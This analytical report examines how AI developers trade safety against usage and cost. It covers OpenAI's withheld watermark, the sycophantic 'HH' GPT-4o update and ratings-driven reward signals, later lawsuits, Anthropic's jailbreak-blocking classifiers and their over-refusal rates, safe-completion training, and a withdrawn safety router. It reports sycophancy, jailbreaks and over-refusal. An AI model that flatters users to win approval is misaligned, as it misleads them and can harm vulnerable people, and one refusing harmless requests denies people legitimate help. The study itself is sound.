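The survey is weak evidence of how many users would have left, because people who said they would use ChatGPT less might not have quit. If 30% of users, with average habits, each cut their use by a fifth, total use would fall by 6%. If only a third of them did what they said, it would fall by 2%. It is easy to threaten to leave when answering a question about an unpopular feature, but changing chatbots takes some effort, and the watermark would have been invisible in daily use, so 30% seems too high. But students who used ChatGPT to cheat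 had a reason not to admit that detection would drive them away, and a few well-publicized false accusations might have put off people who had no objection in 2023.

OpenAI could have found out more by announcing the watermark in one country and comparing use there with use in similar countries. An unannounced test like Google's would not have been enough, because users can't object to a watermark they don't know about. OpenAI had set targets for ChatGPT's usage, so even an uncertain warning of this size would have been hard to ignore.

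The EU rollout comes close to such a trial, but OpenAI's rivals there now have the same duty to mark their text, while in 2023 OpenAI asked users about a watermark that a rival didn't have. If few Europeans leave ChatGPT, that won't show that few users would have left in 2023. It would fit the previous section's argument that a requirement on every developer removes most of the reason to switch.

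OpenAI is using the same method in the EU, so the method alone can't explain its caution elsewhere. OpenAI says starting in one region lets it learn from real use, which is reasonable for a detector that misses so much edited text. But a company that still feared losing users would make the same choice. Anthropic is marking text from its new Claude models worldwide because it doesn't yet have a lasting way to limit the watermark to one region, so a Claude user outside Europe who dislikes the mark can switch to ChatGPT.

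## The flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025 and its usage figures

OpenAI had only a survey to suggest that a watermark might drive users away. In April 2025 it had usage figures for a new version of ChatGPT, which showed that people preferred it and came back to it more often. The employees responsible for the chatbot's tone thought something was off. OpenAI released it anyway and began withdrawing it three days later, after users complained that it flattered them absurdly.

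Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to seek approval by agreeing with people and flattering them. A sycophantic chatbot may accept a false statement because the user believes it, or praise a hopeless business plan. As Fortune pointed out at the time, OpenAI already had a rule against this in its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave: the assistant "exists to help the user, not flatter them".

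### How ratings can teach a model to flatter

ChatGPT users can rate any answer with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of its two accounts of the episode, explains how the company uses these ratings in training. The model writes answers to a prompt, several "reward signals" score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Separate signals may measure whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

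A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, so the ratings are useful. But people also reward answers that please them. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan, and training combines a judgment of quality with a prediction of the user's rating:

score = (1 − w) × quality + w × rating,

where w is the weight on ratings. A candid answer gets 8 for quality and 6 for its rating, and a flattering one gets 5 and 8 (invented numbers). The candid answer scores higher until w passes 0.6. After that, training teaches the model to flatter.

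OpenAI's diagnosis was similar. The April update combined several changes, including a new signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, better use of the chatbot's memory of the user, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In the example, suppose the quality score starts with 80% of the weight and each of three changes takes away 15 points. The candid answer still wins after one or two changes, but the third leaves quality with only 35% of the weight, and the flattering answer wins.

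Researchers had known for years that human preferences could reward flattery. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former technology officials at US government agencies, describes a 2023 Anthropic study that used 266 common misconceptions, such as the belief that lava is the only hazard in a volcanic eruption. Models trained to predict which answers people prefer sometimes rated a well-written answer that endorsed the misconception above a correct one.

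OpenAI had also relied heavily on user preferences before April. In *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, a Wall Street Journal article, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) attribute much of the popularity of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model from May 2024, to training on these preferences. ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on their choices. Early versions trained heavily this way improved little at science or reasoning, but visitors to LM Arena, a public site for comparing models, loved them. One person who worked on the model described the effect on daily users as "like a 'wow' bump". According to Schechner and colleagues, some employees warned that relying too much on user preferences could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept using them in later updates.

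### The version called HH

The fullest account of the April decision is *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had made many candidate updates to GPT-4o and picked the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. They then ran an A/B test, giving different versions to randomly chosen users and comparing their behavior. Four employees said that users preferred the answers from a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

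HH still had to pass what OpenAI called a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to a new model and judge how it behaves. The Model Behavior team, which ran the check, said HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI released HH to everyone by Friday, April 25.

Users complained at once. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the hidden instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation, to tone down the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, called GG, and finished about 24 hours later.

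Withdrawing HH was embarrassing, and OpenAI also gave up the higher rate of return visits that had made HH the winning version. But GG, the version from late March, was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG to preserve its gains in math, science and coding.

HH was in general use for only a few days, so it can't account for most of the harm that people later blamed on ChatGPT. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with the chatbot in 2025. Nine were hospitalized and three died. OpenAI says nobody yet knows how far chatbots cause such crises, or how many of these people would have become ill anyway.

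### What OpenAI tested before the release

| Check | What it covered | Result for HH |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Math, coding, chat performance, personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, but also answers about suicide and health | Among the best candidates |
| A/B test | Ratings, side-by-side preferences, usage | Favorable |
| Hands-on testing by staff | Tone and judgment | "Slightly off" |
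| Sycophancy evaluation | Agreement and flattery | Not part of the release process |

OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but the company did not use their tests to decide whether to release an update. The Times reports that a sycophancy test was still under way. Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Three employees told the Times that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both could be true, since OpenAI concedes that staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o "for a while". The managers who made the decision may have seen only a vague complaint about tone, or they may have known exactly what the team meant, in which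 case OpenAI's account is too generous to them.

An A/B test was a poor way to find the most serious harm. Suppose OpenAI had given each version to 100,000 people. If 50% of one group and 51% of the other came back the next day, the gap would be about 4.5 standard deviations, far too large to be chance. Now suppose a mental health crisis affects 0.07% of users, and the new version raises that rate by a fifth. The old version's group would have 70 cases and the new version's would have 84, and chance alone would produce an increase that large about one time in eight. OpenAI would also have had to look for these cases, and at the time it was not searching conversations for signs of distress.

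Flattery itself is much easier to detect. A tester can ask factual questions, ask them again with a mistaken opinion attached, and count how often the answers change. Such a test might not have shown how HH would respond to a user's anger or delusions, but it would have given Model Behavior a number to compare with the A/B results.

### The study of 981 people

OpenAI already had some evidence that frequent use wasn't always good for users. In late 2024, its researchers and a team at MIT recruited 981 people to use GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and compulsive use. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot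 Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports the results, which appeared in March 2025, a month before the flattering update.

People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the study lonelier, more dependent on it and less social, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. But participants chose how long to talk, and someone whose life got worse during the month may have turned to ChatGPT for company, so the study doesn't show that longer use caused these outcomes. It also had no group without a chatbot. Participants averaged only 5.3 minutes a day, with a maximum of under 28, so the study provides little evidence about people who talked to ChatGPT for hours.

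People randomly assigned to the engaging voice used the chatbot for 6.2 minutes a day, about 40% longer than people assigned to text. Yet at the same level of use, they were less emotionally dependent on it than text users, although this advantage faded with heavy use. A feature that makes people stay longer can therefore be harmless or even helpful for some of them, so time spent is a bad measure of harm as well as of benefit.

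The study gave the safety researchers the idea of suggesting a break to people in very long sessions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the researchers were unsure how hard to push the product team for this. Three employees said that some colleagues considered the study too small and poorly designed. OpenAI did not act on the suggestion until months later, after reports of severe effects on some users.

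OpenAI seems to have had little reason to shelve the reminders to protect its usage figures, because its daily user count includes each person once, however long they stay. A user who takes a break after three hours and returns the next day counts the same as one who talks all night, and a subscriber on a flat fee pays nothing extra for a longer session. The doubts about the study were reasonable, but they were a weak reason not to try something as simple as a reminder. OpenAI could have tested reminders on a few thousand users and learned more than it could from the study.

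### The safer model and the "Code Orange"

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less flattering and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the advocacy group Common Sense Media compared the two and found GPT-5 better at recognizing mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Many users found GPT-5 cold, and OpenAI soon gave paying subscribers access to GPT-4o again.

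At a public question session in late October, Altman acknowledged that some users loved GPT-4o but that it was also "a model that was causing some users harm that they really didn't want". He promised to keep it available to paying adults, at least for now, according to a Wall Street Journal article in To Vima.

That same month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and said the new version wasn't connecting with users. The goal, according to an attached memo, was 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI had declared an earlier Code Orange that spring to deal with sycophancy.

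The October memo is the best evidence in this case that usage figures and safety conflicted. However, the Times paraphrases the remark about users, and the description of the new version as "safer" comes from the reporters, so Turley may not have been blaming the safety changes. GPT-5 had a lukewarm reception for other reasons too, and a popular image generator had just taken Google's Gemini briefly to the top of the app store. A company can also gain 5% more users by making a chatbot faster or more reliable.

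OpenAI continued its safety work during the Code Orange. In October it announced changes to GPT-5 that it said had cut responses that didn't meet its mental health guidelines by 65%. It was also making the chatbot friendlier again, and it let users choose among several personalities. Altman said the company had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues".

In December Altman declared a "code red" and told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", the kind of data that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. OpenAI says it had adjusted its training to keep this feedback from becoming too powerful, and that it balances the feedback with expert review. OpenAI still missed its target of one billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

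### Retirement, lawsuits and new rules

OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. The company said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. People briefed on the decision told the Journal that OpenAI was also removing the model because it found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain. More than 20,000 people signed petitions opposing GPT-4o's removal or making related demands. One user said the model had talked him out of suicide.

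By then OpenAI had little to lose. Fortune (2026) reported that about 100,000 daily users remained, while the Journal said there could be hundreds of thousands. If 300,000 people had each canceled a $20 monthly subscription, OpenAI would have lost $72 million a year. The first attempt to retire GPT-4o, in August 2025, had been far riskier because most people were using that model then.

*OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026) reports that GPT-4o still had the highest sycophancy score of any OpenAI model when it left ChatGPT. Its successors therefore scored lower, which fits the comparisons of GPT-5 with GPT-4o, but scoring below GPT-4o is an easy standard to meet.

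In May 2025, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems such as deception or a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when an A/B test looked good. This was the right rule, because it would have stopped HH. In July, Georgetown Law objected that OpenAI had not published the technical details of its fixes or helped anyone verify them independently. In December, executives overruled employees who wanted to delay GPT-5.2 to improve it. The company was still willing to release a model over staff objections when competition was strong, though this doesn't show that it broke its promise, since the employees are not reported to have raised a safety problem.

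The legal consequences are still growing. Adam Raine, a California teenager, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, and Digitalic's *Sycophancy* reported in July 2026 that the case was heading for a jury. A California judge combined 13 other suits early in 2026. In June, Florida became the first state to sue. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office, accuses the company of suppressing internal safety warnings.

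On October 14 eight more states sued OpenAI, alleging that it designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable so that people would trust it and use it for longer (People's Daily Online, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it already has protections for children and that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026). An average that low can still include a small number of very heavy users, who are the people the lawsuits are mostly about.

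### A mistake about users or a decision about growth

The lack of good tests only partly explains the April release. OpenAI had no finished test for sycophancy, but a competitor had built one three years earlier, and flattery was against OpenAI's own rules for the model. OpenAI could have had a basic test if it had made one a priority. The lack of tests is a much better excuse for harms to vulnerable people over weeks of conversation, because nobody in 2025 had a good way to measure them.

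OpenAI says it misread what users wanted. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the shorter account it published first, the company says it "focused too much on short-term feedback". It took people's liking HH and returning to it as evidence that HH was good for them. Months later, a company spokesperson defended a similar idea, telling the Times that return visits show ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". Return visits often do show that, but people also return to things that flatter them. Polaroid's managers had a comparable belief about where profit comes from, which led them to neglect digital cameras without planning to suppress them.

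The quick withdrawal supports OpenAI's explanation, because a company that knew HH was harmful and wanted the extra visits would have had less reason to withdraw it after one weekend. The support is limited, since the most vocal users hated HH and keeping it could have driven away more users than it attracted.

Critics think OpenAI put growth ahead of a risk it knew about. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, says some of the harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Georgetown Law points out that OpenAI had cut its safety staff and testing time before the update. Those cuts make carelessness more likely, but nothing shows that more safety staff would have stopped HH, since a team at OpenAI had already objected to it.

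The mistaken belief better explains the April release. The people who released HH had good results from every formal test and one unquantified objection. They were wrong to overrule that objection, as OpenAI admits, but they probably did not think they were trading users' safety for return visits. HH was also likely to bring new growth, so they weren't releasing it to protect existing revenue.

The critics' explanation better fits what OpenAI did after it understood the problem. The company restored GPT-4o for paying users, and two months later its chief executive promised to keep the model while acknowledging that it had harmed some of them. OpenAI said subscribers needed more time to adapt, and making the model optional greatly reduced the number of people exposed to it. But a developer with no subscriptions to lose would have found it easier to retire the model in August, when OpenAI first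 tried to.

More evidence may come from an investigation that a coalition of 42 state attorneys general opened before the October lawsuits (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). The best records of Kodak's business in the 1970s also came from a legal case, a lawsuit. In June the coalition subpoenaed documents on user engagement, retention and "model sycophancy", according to a Journal report quoted by Goddard (2026) in *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General*. If OpenAI estimated how many users it would lose by making its chatbot less flattering, that estimate should be among the documents requested.

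## Safety methods that developers adopted despite a measured cost

OpenAI and Anthropic have put safety methods into their main products after their measurements showed that the methods lowered test scores, required more computing or caused more refusals of harmless requests. But OpenAI also withheld its first text watermark and, despite its own staff's doubts, released a ChatGPT update that flattered users.

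### Training on human preferences

OpenAI trained GPT-3, its main language model from 2020, to predict the next word of text from the internet. As a result, GPT-3 often continued an instruction instead of following it. When researchers asked in French for a story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it replied with a list of other story assignments.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into a set of models called InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a second model to predict their rankings. This second model supplied the reward signal for further training.

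This training made the model worse on some standard tests. The scores below are for the largest models, which were given a few worked examples in each prompt.

| Test | GPT-3 | After preference training | With ordinary text mixed in | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SQuADv2) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 | All |
| Reading with arithmetic (DROP) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 | 74% |
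| French to English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 | 76% |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 | All |

The researchers recovered most of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the final stage. The model then had to do well on a combined goal, roughly

preference score + γ × fit to ordinary text,

where γ, set at 27.8, controls how much the ordinary text counts. Mixing in the text doubled the training time for this stage. Even so, training the largest InstructGPT model took only about 1.6% of the computing that had gone into GPT-3. The researchers also tried a simpler remedy, a stronger penalty for drifting away from the original model. On a small model, even 100 times the usual penalty didn't restore the scores.

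The table makes the remedy look slightly more effective than it was. Without worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP, a reading comprehension benchmark. Preference training cut the score to 13.1 and the mixed training raised it only to 15.2, so a customer who needed that skill would have noticed the decline.

Most customers wanted something else. The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, to those from GPT-3 with 175 billion. A smaller model is much cheaper to run, so OpenAI could offer better answers at lower cost. About half of the traffic from businesses building on OpenAI's models already went through InstructGPT before it became the default, according to VentureBeat. OpenAI made it the default in January 2022,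 and OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) calls this the first time the company had applied its alignment research to its product. (The default models used a slightly different training method, so the table is only a guide to what customers lost.)

InstructGPT is therefore a weak example of a developer giving something up for safety. The share of users who leave, s in the earlier formula b − k − sm, was effectively negative. The safety gains were also mixed. On tasks such as summarizing a text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. It wrote about 25% fewer toxic passages when the prompt asked for respectful language, but no fewer without that request, and far more when the prompt asked for offensive ones. OpenAI warned that a model that follows instructions better may also be easier to misuse. Training on people's preferences later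 helped make ChatGPT flatter its users.

### Filters for weapons information

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a better test, because few customers gain anything from them. They are filters designed to block detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One filter screens the user's question, and another screens Claude's answer as Claude writes it and can stop it partway. The name comes from a written set of rules, or constitution, that lists restricted topics, such as acquiring restricted chemicals, and permitted ones, such as high-school chemistry (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*). A language model writes example questions and answers for each topic, other software translates and rewords them, and the filters are trained on the results.

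The main threat is jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. In automated tests, Claude refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts with filters and 14% without them.

An early prototype of the filters refused far too many harmless requests, so the researchers trained smaller filters under new rules. The new filters added 23.7% to the computing needed to run Claude. At that rate, a service that spent $100 million a year on running its model would spend another $23.7 million. The filters also raised Claude's refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, but that estimate is rough because it rests on only about 19 extra refusals.

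Anthropic began using the filters with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary commitments, requires stronger protections once a model might give serious help to people trying to make such weapons. Anthropic had not yet determined whether Opus 4 was that capable, but turned the protections on as a precaution. It acknowledged "moderate compute overhead" and some false alarms, and said it might remove or adjust the protections if they proved unnecessary. It also limited the inconvenience by applying the filters to a narrow set of topics and giving some users access to models without the filters' restrictions on answers.

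A much cheaper version followed in January 2026. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, first replaced the two filters with one that reads the question and answer together. This worked better but cost half as much again. They then saved money by using the expensive filter only on suspicious conversations. If the expensive filter costs 1 unit per conversation, the total cost per conversation is

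cost of the first check + share passed on × 1.

If a smaller filter runs the first check, using a third of a unit of computation, and passes on 10% of traffic, the total is 0.43 units. The final system replaced the smaller filter with a probe, which computes a weighted sum of numbers that Claude has already produced while writing its answer. In the paper's example, a probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token and a small separate model needs about 8 billion, so the first check adds almost no computation. With 5.5% of traffic passed on, the total is about 0.055 units, roughly an eighth of the total with the smaller filter.

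| System | Computing cost (original = 100) | Requests refused per million | Serious weaknesses found per million test queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair of filters | 100 | 730 | 18.7 |
| One filter reading question and answer together | 150 | 380 | 8.9 |
| Small filter first, then a larger one | 27.8 | 360 | 8.8 |
| Probe first, then a larger filter | 3.5 | 500 | 5.1 |

If the original filters added 23.7% to computing costs, 3.5% of that is about 0.8%, which is close to the "roughly 1%" reported in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. At 1%, a service with a $100 million computing bill would pay about $1 million more to run the filters.

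The fall in refusals is less impressive than Anthropic makes it sound. The company reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% comes from the 2025 study. In the 2026 paper's comparison, the rate for the original filters is 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third. The final system also refuses more requests than the two versions before it.

The savings don't seem to have weakened the protection. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 queries to the final system, compared with 13 in 695,000 queries to the original. At the original rate, they would have found three or four in the final system on average, and one or none about one time in nine. The final system may well be safer, but one weakness is too few to be sure.

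Anthropic's researchers wrote in a 2025 paper that the filters "maintain deployment viability" at their original costs, but in a 2026 paper they wrote that almost the same figures "limited the deployment viability" of the system. The first paper argued that the filters were practical and the second that they needed replacing, so neither is a neutral assessment of the costs. Still, Anthropic accepted those costs for months before it had a less costly alternative.

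### Limited answers in place of refusals

OpenAI used to train its models either to answer a question fully or to refuse it, depending on what the user seemed to intend. This made safety and usefulness conflict more than necessary. For example, a question about setting off fireworks could come from a licensed professional or someone building a bomb. OpenAI's o3 model gave a full technical answer to one version of this question but refused another that asked for the same information in more suspicious words.

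*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes safe-completion training, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 to replace training on hard refusals. OpenAI trains the model based on the safety of its answer instead of the user's apparent intent. If a full answer would be dangerous, the model can give general information or suggest a safer alternative. For example, someone who asks how car thieves work can get an overview of well-known methods but no practical instructions.

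During training, each answer earns

reward = helpfulness × safety,

with both scores between 0 and 1. Suppose a full answer to a dangerous question scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a bare refusal 0.1 and 1, and a limited answer 0.6 and 1 (invented numbers). Their rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so the model learns to give the limited answer. Multiplying the scores means that no amount of helpfulness can make up for a severe violation. It can make up for a slight one, though. An answer that scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.8 for safety earns 0.72 and beats the fully safe one.

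To test the method, OpenAI trained two otherwise matching models, one to refuse and one to give safe completions. It then showed outside reviewers both models' answers to a sample of 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts related to illegal behavior. The reviewers judged safety for themselves, without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal model's 30% of the time, and the rest were ties.

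GPT-5 did better than o3 by similar margins, but those models differ in many other ways, so the matched pair is the better evidence. OpenAI also scored helpfulness with an automatic grader, and the new method raised scores on clearly malicious prompts by more than a point on a four-point scale. Part of that gain arose because the scale gives the lowest mark to a bare refusal and a higher one to a refusal with some safety advice.

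The conflict remained, because on malicious prompts about illegal activity, the model trained on safe completions was slightly less safe than the matched model trained to refuse. The researchers think the additional failures were probably less serious, and across their tests, unsafe answers tended to be milder under the new method. A reward that lets helpfulness outweigh a small violation could produce this pattern. All the tests were OpenAI's own, and they covered only single responses, so they don't show whether someone could piece together something dangerous from many limited answers.

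Safe completions seem to have made ChatGPT both safer and more useful on questions with unclear intent. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of similar research on replacing bare refusals with explanations and safer alternatives. But OpenAI gave up very little that it measured, so safe completions are good evidence that research can reduce what a developer has to give up for safety, but poor evidence that a developer will accept a large loss.

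### A safety feature that OpenAI removed

OpenAI removed a safety feature when the system that supplied it became expensive. GPT-5 came with a router, software that chose which model answered each message. It sent difficult questions to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. In September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said OpenAI was testing the same approach for safety. When a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional topics, he said, ChatGPT might switch to a model designed to handle them "with extra care" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

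That December OpenAI withdrew the router from ChatGPT's free plan and from Go, a low-priced subscription. The Decoder reports that, according to a source familiar with the matter, the router had reduced the number of daily users because reasoning models could take minutes to answer. The router also cost money, as soon after its launch use of reasoning models had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among subscribers to the more expensive Plus plan. OpenAI said it withdrew the router because free and Go users preferred the ordinary chat experience. It kept the router for Plus and Pro subscribers and said it might restore it to the free plan once the technology improved.

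The rollback also removed the safety feature for free and Go users. This is the clearest case of a developer dropping a working safeguard along with something that hurt both its usage and its budget. Most of the cost presumably came from sending ordinary difficult questions to slow models, so the rollback doesn't show that OpenAI objected to the safeguard itself. If the standard model had also become good enough at handling people in distress, users may have lost little. But OpenAI could have kept the router for sensitive conversations alone, which would have cost much less than running it on everything. Anthropic made its filters affordable this way, by running the expensive check only on the few conversations that needed it.

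### What made adoption possible

InstructGPT and safe completions both gave users better answers, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to adopt them regardless of its views on safety. Anthropic's filters mainly protect potential victims of a weapon, very few of whom choose a chatbot for that reason.

Anthropic adopted the filters with the launch of Claude Opus 4, eight months before the version with 1% compute overhead arrived, so the lower overhead can't explain that decision. Researchers had already reduced refusals from the prototype's level, which probably made the launch possible. The lower overhead makes it easier for Anthropic to keep the filters if competition gets tougher.

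In a later review of its scaling policy, Anthropic says this earlier commitment "did incentivize us to develop stronger safeguards" and gives the filters as its example. Anthropic has a reason to make its policy look good, but the 2025 paper, published before Opus 4 came out, already described the work as part of the policy's commitments. A written promise with a trigger also gives safety staff something to point to when a launch is near. Still, Anthropic can rewrite its own policy, and it admits in the same review that other parts had not worked out as hoped. This promise was also fairly easy to keep. It would have been much harder if the filters had annoyed one user in ten, but hardly any ordinary customers need detailed information about nerve agents.

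None of the papers on these three methods gives fear of lawsuits as a reason, though a company would be unlikely to put that in a research paper. A more likely example of a safety measure motivated by that fear is a change OpenAI announced on October 30, 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*, reports that ChatGPT will give people under 18 less practical information about weapons. The limits will apply even in conversations that seem harmless, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Tightens ChatGPT Weapons Rules for Teens and Adds Violence Safeguards* (2026). OpenAI is knowingly giving up some usefulness, which safe completions were supposed to avoid.

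The announcement came 16 days after eight states sued OpenAI over harm to young users and other issues. The timing suggests that legal pressure influenced the decision, but OpenAI hasn't said so, and it may have been planning the change for months.

### The methods that never become public

These cases can't show how often developers adopt costly safety methods, because developers mostly publish the ones they use. Ouyang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that a technique with a high alignment tax "might not see adoption". A technique rejected for this reason usually won't appear in a product and may never be published. The unreleased watermark became widely known through a newspaper that had seen internal documents, and the objections to HH became widely known through interviews with employees.

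The public record could mislead us about how often developers drop safety methods. Suppose we know of three methods that developers adopted and one that they dropped. If every method becomes public, developers dropped one in four. If every adopted method becomes public but only one in twenty dropped methods does, the one we know of represents about 20, and developers dropped about 20 out of 23. We would see the same public record in both cases. Kodak's letters to shareholders are incomplete in the same way.

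Researchers measured how safety methods affected test scores, computing needs and refusals, all of which engineers can work on. None of the papers reports how many customers left because of a safety method, or how many would have left for a rival that didn't use one. OpenAI's 2023 watermark survey came closest to measuring this, but OpenAI never published it.
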